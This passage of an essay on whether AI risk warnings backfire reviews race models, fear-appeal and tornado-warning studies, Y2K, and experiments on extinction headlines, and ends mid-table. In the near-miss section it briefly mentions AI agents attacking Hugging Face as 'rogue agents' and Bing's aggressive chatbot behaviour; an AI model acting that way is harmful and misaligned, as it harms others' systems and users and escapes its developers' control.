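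Drawing in new teams is an example of what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an attention hazard, the risk created by merely drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already public. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public discussion of the most effective ones makes the search easier. For example, defenders who talk mainly about viral attacks may suggest to an enemy that viruses are a promising weapon. Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire, because the enemy may conclude that it is valuable.

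Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard needs some adjustment for AI because it involves an enemy looking for a way to cause harm. Most people who start an AI company after reading a warning want the benefits and think they can avoid the harm. The hazard also shrinks as the idea becomes common knowledge.

Bostrom thought that research into existential risks probably reduces them on balance, and that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it didn't exist. He didn't conclude that people should keep quiet, and three years later he published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of advanced AI.

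### An illustration: one warning, two decisions

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model the choice of whether to enter the race, which many warnings are meant to influence. The following illustration adds that choice, again with invented numbers.

An actor, which could be a company or a government, is deciding whether to build advanced AI. It believes that its rival will build it anyway and that an accident would hurt everyone equally. The harm from an accident then drops out of its decision, because staying out would not protect it. What remains is the chance of getting the prize without an accident, set against the cost of taking part. The actor races if

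(1 − r) · q · V > c

where r is the risk of an accident, q the chance of winning, V the value of the prize and c the cost. Let q be 0.5 and c be 3 throughout.

| What the actor believes | r | V | Expected gain, before the cost of 3 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any warning | 0.1 | 5 | 2.25 | Holds back |
| AI is more dangerous than it thought | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | Holds back |
| AI is more powerful than it thought | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Races |
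| Both | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | Races |
| Both, and the rival would match its restraint | 0.2 | 10 | 4 − 4 = 0 | Holds back |

In the last row, holding back does prevent accidents, because the rival holds back too. If the actor would lose L = 20 in an accident, the expected accident loss from racing is now 0.2 × 20 = 4, which eliminates the gain.

The same warning about danger and power makes the actor race or hold back, depending on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With these numbers, the actor holds back if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the rival would do the same.

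The accident risk that would stop an actor from racing also depends on its rival. Once the actor values the prize at 10, it has to believe the risk is at least 40% before it will stop racing against a rival who will build regardless. If the rival would match its restraint, 8% is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk close to 100%, and anyone who believes them should hold back in either case, since (1 − r) is then close to zero and the prize is almost worthless. A warning is therefore dangerous when it leaves people thinking that AI is immensely valuable and moderately risky.

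The rival's restraint has to depend on the actor's. If the rival would stay out whatever the actor did, the actor could race alone and be certain of winning. Its expected gain would be 8 − 4 = 4, which is more than the cost, so it would race. A warning that only made the rival look timid could therefore speed up the race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of artificial superintelligence make the competition between states a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side does better by racing only if the other races, so restraint can be stable once each side expects it of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If these arguments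 are right, a warning does far more good if it convinces both sides at once than if it convinces only one.

The Manhattan Project shows how a belief about a rival can persist after the rival stops being a threat. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The project went ahead partly out of fear of a German bomb. Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join the project but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Hitler had no bomb and could be defeated without one.

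### Does a larger shared danger deter anyone?

In the illustration, the actor ignores the size of the accident because it assumes that the rival will build anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model on this point. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The leader pays an investment cost, I, and wins a prize, V, if its AGI is safe, which has probability π. If the AGI isn't safe, both states suffer a catastrophe, D. With nothing for the runner-up, the payoffs are:

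- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the first amount is larger. The catastrophe term is the same in both amounts, so it cancels, and the state deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π. Making D a hundred times larger does not change that threshold. Tan also notes that a larger catastrophe widens the range of cases in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

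This is a mathematical futility argument, but it applies only to warnings about the size of a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe does not cancel, because an AI that causes one wins its owner nothing. If I is 3, lowering π from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the prize needed to justify deployment from 3.3 to 5. A credible warning that the technology is likely to fail therefore makes a developer wait longer, even in this bleak model.

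The argument becomes one of perversity when each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. A state that follows then leaves the lead to someone less careful, so leading has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If a developer gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance, and values a catastrophe at −50, the premium is 5. A warning that doubles the developer's estimate of the harm also doubles the premium, to 10, so the people most frightened of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. This is the reasoning Coxon described at Anthropic, that careful people had better build AI first.

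A weakness of Tan's model is that it compares leading only with following, not with a world in which nobody deploys. That may be fair for the last days of a race, the stage the model is meant for, but it leaves out the outcome that most people who issue extinction warnings hope for. Tan proposes penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AI and sharing the prize so that coming second is bearable. Governments could impose both, so warnings could reduce the danger by prompting governments to act, even if they deter no developer directly.

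Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, g. As long as the better AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

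The firms race if that risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can go no faster than is safe without a government requiring it. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The boundaries depend on how fast a firm's profits rise with its own capability (α) and fall with its rival's (β). The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 lies between them. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

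A warning that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.9 to 1.1 would take them past the upper boundary and rule out all-out racing. But if they also learned that AI was more profitable, raising α from 2 to 3, the boundaries would rise to 1 and 1.5, and a hazard of 0.9 would fall in the range where the firms can only race. As in the illustration, the firms slow down when they learn that AI is more dangerous and speed up when they learn that it is more powerful. This calculation assumes that the hazard is constant once AI is ahead of safety.

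The two models differ mainly on whether restraint can lower the risk of catastrophe. In Tan's model, a follower faces the same catastrophe as the leader and can do nothing about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses stops pushing the frontier further from safety, which lowers the risk at least until its rival catches up and gives the rival a chance to pause too. Which model applies better probably depends on how far the race has progressed and whether one pause could lead to another.

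### Warnings that disclose capabilities

Some warnings also reveal what a company has built. A departing employee might describe an unreleased model, or a company might say its latest system is too dangerous to sell. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that such disclosures add to the danger, but Fudenberg and Koh find that they can reduce it.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time until it deploys its model. A firm that has promised to go slowly can cheat during this delay. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a cheating firm gains a lead of three months' work at full speed before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a slow pace only if the delay is short enough. They therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who track a company's internal models.

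The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't react to what the others do, so they can use information only to judge how hard they must compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact repeatedly and can respond to cheating by racing, so information helps them trust each other. Disclosure is more likely to help when companies are trying to monitor a slowdown, and more likely to hurt when each is making a final push to finish first.

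The rival's prior beliefs also matter. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that an actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, and one that learns it is far behind may give up. A warning that exaggerates a competitor's progress could cause the first mistake, and an accurate one could correct it.

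### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risks because something has become safer, as in Hirschman's example of drivers who take less care because they wear seatbelts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which the extra risk-taking can outweigh the added safety.

Two states are learning how to use a powerful new technology. Each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it knows more. The most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −e for losing, where e is enmity, which again measures how badly each state minds losing.

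In one example with low enmity, one state is ahead of the other. If the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it at every stage of the race. Above about 17%, the state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version.

Now suppose engineers reduce the danger from just over 20% to just under 17%. Each deployment is safer, but both states now deploy the most capable version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises. Further safety improvements lower that chance again, because the states are already taking the greatest risk available to them. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, so the states may do worse if they fail to coordinate on it.

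Risk compensation is sometimes a reason to worry about safety research, but it mostly makes states more cautious after a warning. If a warning leads both states to believe that the danger is 21% when it is still 16%, they hold back. The warning could cause harm later if it prompts research that makes the technology only somewhat safer, or an announcement that the problem is under control, because the states may then deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore describes a way false reassurance could lead to a disaster, but it gives no reason to think that frightening people makes them reckless.

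Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. With higher enmity, the technology has to be more dangerous before the states hold back, so a warning that also portrays the other side as an enemy has to be more alarming to have the same effect. A state slightly behind can be especially dangerous when enmity is high, because cutting corners may be its only chance of winning. A state hopelessly behind tends to give up.

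### Testing the models on people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They made fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk to themselves was high, so danger deterred them somewhat. But they also responded to their position in the race and to what their rivals did. Once the researchers accounted for these, participants' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices.

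This supports the models' emphasis on rivals, but the volunteers faced a private risk, which each player could reduce by being careful. In Tan's model the risk is shared and the follower can't escape it, and the study doesn't test whether people ignore that kind of danger. The volunteers also didn't have to decide whether to believe a campaigner, or a chief executive with a financial stake in the company.

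None of the models contains a public warning. Competitors in them already know the risks, so applying the results to a warning means assuming that it changes their beliefs in a particular way. Separate evidence is needed on whether a minister who reads an open letter comes away thinking about AI's danger, its power or competition from China. Estimating the size of the effect also requires realistic numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attempts this for racing in general. It separately estimates the effects of impatience, of harm that falls on others and of the contest itself, but these estimates are reliable only if its assumptions about AI progress are.

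Tan writes that competition between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as experts were warning about AI risk, which he says is consistent with his model. But the speedup is equally consistent with warnings having had no effect while better technology and more money accelerated the race, or with warnings having slowed a race that would otherwise have gone even faster.

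## What research on other hazards says about alarming and repeated warnings

Researchers who model an AI race assume that a warning changes what people believe. Studies of smoking, vaccination, storms and climate change have tested how frightening messages affect people. Most of this work is relevant to the complacency effect, because its subjects were members of the public deciding what to do about a danger. It is a much poorer guide to how rival companies or governments respond.

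### Controlling the fear instead of the danger

A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that such messages can misfire. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave lectures on tooth decay to American high-school students, and the most frightening lecture changed the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach described. People may avoid thinking about the subject, turn on the person who raised it, or forget the message and play down the threat.

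Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an explanation in 1992 for why fear moves some people to act and not others. Her extended parallel process model became one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*. It works like this:

1. Someone hears a warning and judges the threat: how severe the harm would be, and how likely it is to affect him. If the threat seems minor or remote, he ignores the message.
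2. If the threat frightens him, he judges efficacy: would the recommended action work, and could he take it?
3. If efficacy seems high enough for the size of the threat, he controls the danger by taking the action.
4. If efficacy seems too low, he controls the fear instead. He avoids the subject, decides that the danger is exaggerated, or gets angry with whoever warned him.

Earlier theorists had separated controlling fear from controlling danger, and according to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, Witte made fear itself part of the theory again. Under her model, a scarier message should make people less likely to act when they see nothing useful to do, which would be a complacency effect.

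Extinction warnings seem to fit Witte's model closely. The harm could hardly be more severe and everyone is susceptible, but few readers can take a protective step comparable to getting a vaccine. John Sherman's advice that campaigners should persuade people they can make a difference also fits the model. The model might explain some of the hostility towards people who issue the warnings, although listeners who suspect a company leader of marketing may have good reasons.

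The analogy with health is imperfect, because a tetanus vaccine protects a person whatever the neighbours do, whereas a call to a legislator matters only if many other people call too. A warning that millions of people hear at once could therefore raise efficacy along with fear. Efficacy also varies widely between audiences, because a minister or the head of an AI company has real power over the danger. A warning that leads newspaper readers only to manage their fear might lead a minister to act.

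### How often fear appeals backfire

Researchers disagreed for decades about whether fear appeals work. Melanie Tannenbaum, in *Do Scare Tactics Work?*, noted that several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had found positive effects, especially when the message also addressed efficacy. Others had found no effect or a negative one.

She and her colleagues published a more comprehensive meta-analysis in 2015. It covered 127 articles on experiments from 1962 to 2014, with 248 separate samples and over 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The team compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. This is a small effect. If one person were picked at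 random from each group, the one who received the fear appeal would be more persuaded about 58% of the time.

Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, portrayed the threat as severe and likely, and asked for a one-time action rather than a repeated one. But messages without an efficacy statement still worked on average. Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". The pooled studies support Witte's view that efficacy helps, but they don't support the prediction that fear without efficacy makes people less willing to act. This meta-analysis is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that frightening people generally makes them complacent.

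*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which Gerjo Kok and his colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The evidence is limited because researchers measure attitudes far more often than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, vaccine uptake was the same whether or not a flipchart about tetanus included frightening material. The average effect that Tannenbaum and her colleagues found may also be too high, because journals prefer positive results and only 9% of the articles they pooled were unpublished.

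Individual messages can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Albarracín's statement means that no category of message backfired on average, so particular messages may still have done so.

Most of the pooled studies dealt with hazards that have a well-understood remedy. The 2023 extinction statement didn't recommend anything to its readers, so it resembles the weaker kind of fear appeal. Participants also typically saw a message only once, so the results can't show how a decade of extinction warnings affects an audience. Still, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a frightening message about AI pushes people slightly in the intended direction. Researchers have since begun to test this with messages about AI.

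### Sharing a warning and acting on it

Climate change resembles AI risk more than tooth decay does, because no individual can prevent it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention aimed to induce negative emotions with "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change.

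The researchers then asked participants how much they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. They also measured how much of a tedious task participants would do. Participants could complete up to eight pages of picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one real tree for each completed page.

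The negative-emotion message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain from any intervention on any outcome. It also increased willingness to share among sceptics. But the same message appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it appeared to lower support for climate policy among people with low to moderate initial belief in climate change. Counting only shares would have missed these apparent harms. Similarly, the 100 million views of Coxon's resignation post are little evidence of what the viewers went on to do.

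Vlasceanu and her colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a tree seem futile, which would be fatalism of the kind Witte's model predicts, but their results don't establish this. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and everybody did the planting task last, so some participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions now increased planting. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation also reduced planting, yet it raised policy support more than any other intervention did, by 2.6%, so planting fewer trees doesn't necessarily mean caring less about the problem.

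Some messages do move people to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports on another tournament, which identified some effective strategies, but telling people their carbon footprint was not among them.

Policy support matters more for AI than individual actions like planting trees, because most people can affect AI only through politics. Campaigners ought therefore to worry about the backfire among climate sceptics. However, climate sceptics have often hardened their views along party lines over many years. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay from 2023, argues that opinions about AI extinction were weaker and not yet tribal. It warns that advocates could polarise the public by talking down to people or overstating their certainty, since a listener who hears that doom is 99% likely may conclude that the speaker is crazy. If the essay is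 right, the climate result was a poor guide to how the public would react in 2023, but it will become a better one if AI turns into a partisan issue.

Vlasceanu and colleagues report that, in a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public could predict the effects on planting better than simple rules such as "interventions would have no effect". This is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of which AI warnings will backfire.

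### Does crying wolf cost lives?

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with higher and lower shares of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The obvious explanation is that false alarms led people to stop sheltering when warned.

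Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, however, not whether anyone ignored a warning. Later researchers asked residents directly, with conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but also that residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate. It is hard to see how people could be responding to a rate they don't know. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that the real rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

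Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who believed the weather service often raised false alarms trusted it less, and so did people who believed it often missed tornadoes. Experts who keep quiet to protect their credibility can therefore also lose it if people think they failed to warn of a real danger.

Even if false alarms do make people complacent about tornadoes, warnings about AI may affect people differently. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and everyone can see whether a tornado came. Tornadoes are also frequent enough for people to learn how reliable the warnings are. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no base rate, and nobody will ever be able to announce that the danger has passed. A weather service also regains some trust whenever a tornado arrives as forecast. Because no one would survive an extinction, people who warn of one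 can regain trust only through smaller events that confirm part of what they said.

How much trust a warner deserves to lose depends on what he predicted. Suppose a reader is undecided between believing a warner's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years and believing that there is no risk at all, and gives each a probability of 50%. Ten years later, everyone is still alive. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now believe the warner's estimate with these probabilities:

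| Warner's estimate for the decade | Reader's belief in it beforehand | Reader's belief in it ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

An uneventful decade would therefore discredit a near-certain prediction of disaster within that decade, but would be only weak evidence against an estimate like Hubinger's. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster only if somebody builds superintelligence, so a decade in which nobody builds it is no evidence against their prediction. The public may not keep track of that condition, however.

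### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that near misses, in which a disaster almost happens, often make people less careful. They described a spacecraft project to participants who included NASA staff, and varied only how the mission ended. Participants gave similar ratings to a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck and one whose mission simply succeeded. In a simulation of driving a rover on Mars, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to risk bad weather.

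Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) later found that people who heard that a hurricane had passed without harm took fewer precautions against the next one. When the description stressed how close the storm had come to causing damage, this effect disappeared or reversed.

A warning can influence how people understand a near miss. After the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a reader could conclude that companies can contain rogue agents, or that the agents might have done terrible damage if they had been more capable. On Dillon and Tinsley's evidence, people may lean towards the comforting conclusion by default, and a warning that focuses on how much worse the incident could have been might counteract this.

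*AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues, more optimistically, that frightening incidents already change minds. It cites the aggressive behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which seemed to make some sceptics take the danger more seriously, though its author had not reviewed reactions systematically. The hurricane analogy is also weak in one respect, because everybody agrees that a hurricane passing offshore could have hit the town, but experts disagree about whether a misbehaving chatbot is a near miss for serious harm.

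### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

The faults described in warnings about the year 2000 computer bug were real, but how much damage they would have done without repairs is still disputed. A fault that engineers missed could do real harm. In Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their child would have Down's syndrome. Sceptics fairly pointed out that some countries and many small businesses had done little to prepare and suffered few serious problems, though these often relied on fewer computers or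 on software that somebody else had repaired.

People could test for the year-2000 problem by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing what broke. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, nobody will have a comparable test to show what the slowdown prevented.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text generator, raised the same difficulty on a small scale. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce spam or fake news. It released larger versions in stages, then the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Outsiders had built a comparable model by August, so the delay probably wouldn't have stopped a determined propagandist for long. The episode may have encouraged suspicions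 of hype, but people still paid attention to later AI warnings. The extinction statement, which OpenAI's chief executive signed four years later, drew worldwide attention.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk, worried in 2023 that the warnings had been "too successful too soon". He thought it would probably be more than ten years before AI could cause extinction. He feared that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and its more ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and that the politicians who had spoken up would look silly. Leaders might then be harder to persuade just as the most dangerous period was beginning. He didn't conclude that the warnings had been a mistake, but he advised campaigners to be open about how uncertain the timing was and to build good relationships with researchers on present harms, who might seem to have been right.

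Some readers replied that AI would keep getting more impressive, so nobody would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. Another answered that impressive products that seemed harmless would lead the public to dismiss the danger. So far, events have fit the first view better. Amodei described a loss of interest after 2024, but progress has been fast, and Coxon's warning in 2026 reached far more people than similar earlier posts. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was worried about a world in which dangerous AI takes much longer to arrive, and three years is too short a time to rule that out.

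### Warnings that name an action

In late 2026 officials and companies issued a different kind of AI warning. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to resist quantum computers). Two days later the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

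According to MeriTalk, the agency's instructions to operators of classified and military networks included making an inventory of the cryptography they depend on, writing the new standards into purchases and planning to replace hardware. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that operators were to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organisations everywhere to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

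In Witte's terms, this warning gives a network administrator both a threat and a good deal of efficacy. He knows which systems to check and how to fix them, and his employer can count how many he has finished. An extinction warning gives its readers no comparable steps to take. One columnist at TechCentral.ie dismissed most predictions of AI doom as not worth reading, and complained of people feeling "worn down and degraded" by them, but he took the encryption warnings seriously. He is only one reader, and he may have been persuaded by the more immediate danger those warnings described rather than by the action they named.

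The message was far from perfect. On the same day, a joint statement by the NSA and two other government offices said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question, while still calling for rapid upgrades. Hindustan Times' *'Do not ignore this'* reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two descriptions. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway. Anthropic's discovery also cast some doubt on the recommended remedy, although specialists said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. If the upgrades succeed, nothing will happen, and some people will compare the affair to the year-2000 bug.

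Telling people what to do isn't enough if they have reasons not to do it. An organisation that replaces its encryption is safer whatever its competitors do, but the laboratories asked to pause in the 2023 open letter had to consider whether their rivals would pause too.

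## Experiments with AI risk messages

Research on warnings about tornadoes and tetanus is only a rough guide to how people react to warnings about AI. In the past few years, researchers have tested AI risk warnings directly by showing people headlines, articles or talks and then asking what they thought. The largest of these studies is about the displacement effect.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

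About a month after the extinction statement of May 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial, quoting its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American*. Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

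Critics don't always explain how talk of extinction would distract people from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and questions its causal steps. One step is that extinction talk brings hype and investment into AI, which then distract people from current harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other. Another step is that extinction talk makes technology executives prominent in the debate, where they lobby for self-regulation. Such lobbying could certainly distract from current harms, but the executives might be just as prominent if nobody talked about extinction.

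Psychologists have proposed a more general mechanism, the finite pool of worry. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have a limited capacity for worry, and Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change. If this is right, someone who starts to worry about extinction will worry less about something else, quite possibly another problem with AI. The evidence is mixed. Weber and her colleagues found that the COVID-19 pandemic took attention away from climate change but didn't make people less worried about it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that AI worries rarely compete in this way.

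In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested displacement on individual readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

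Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

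- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause the problem, or be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is it to happen within ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it happened?

Study 1 used only the first measure. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two because they realised that the capability question might be mixing them together. This is how the people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group:

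| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | P value | P value after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
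| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

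The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1 they also increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, the opposite of displacement. That increase was smaller in Study 3 and was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

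The only result that supports displacement is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2. People who had just read about the end of humanity seemed to find immediate harms less significant, perhaps because a biased hiring program looks minor by comparison. But the same group rated immediate harms as more likely, and the drop didn't recur in Study 3. The figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a real drop of 0.4 unlikely unless British readers, who took part only in Study 2, react differently. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which describes the results more fairly than their title does.

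In Study 3, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because some of them did not take existential harm to mean everyone dying.

The experiments don't show what happens when newsrooms run one story in place of another. The control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace a story about immediate harms for anyone. The survey then asked everyone about immediate harms, which would have reminded even distracted participants of bias and job losses. Weber's pandemic result suggests that this matters, because attention to an issue can fall while worry about it stays the same.

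Legislatures are even further from what Hoes and Gilardi tested, because a committee can run out of time for a problem that still worries its members. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

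Reading five short texts once is also very different from seeing years of front-page coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it cites the experiments and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

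### Do warnings make people more concerned?

The same experiments are the best evidence that extinction warnings make people more worried about extinction, although they measured that worry only a few minutes after people read a headline. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied the effect of listening to the argument for an hour.

The event was a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

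Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people giving a higher estimate afterwards, six giving a lower one and the rest giving the same one.

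| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
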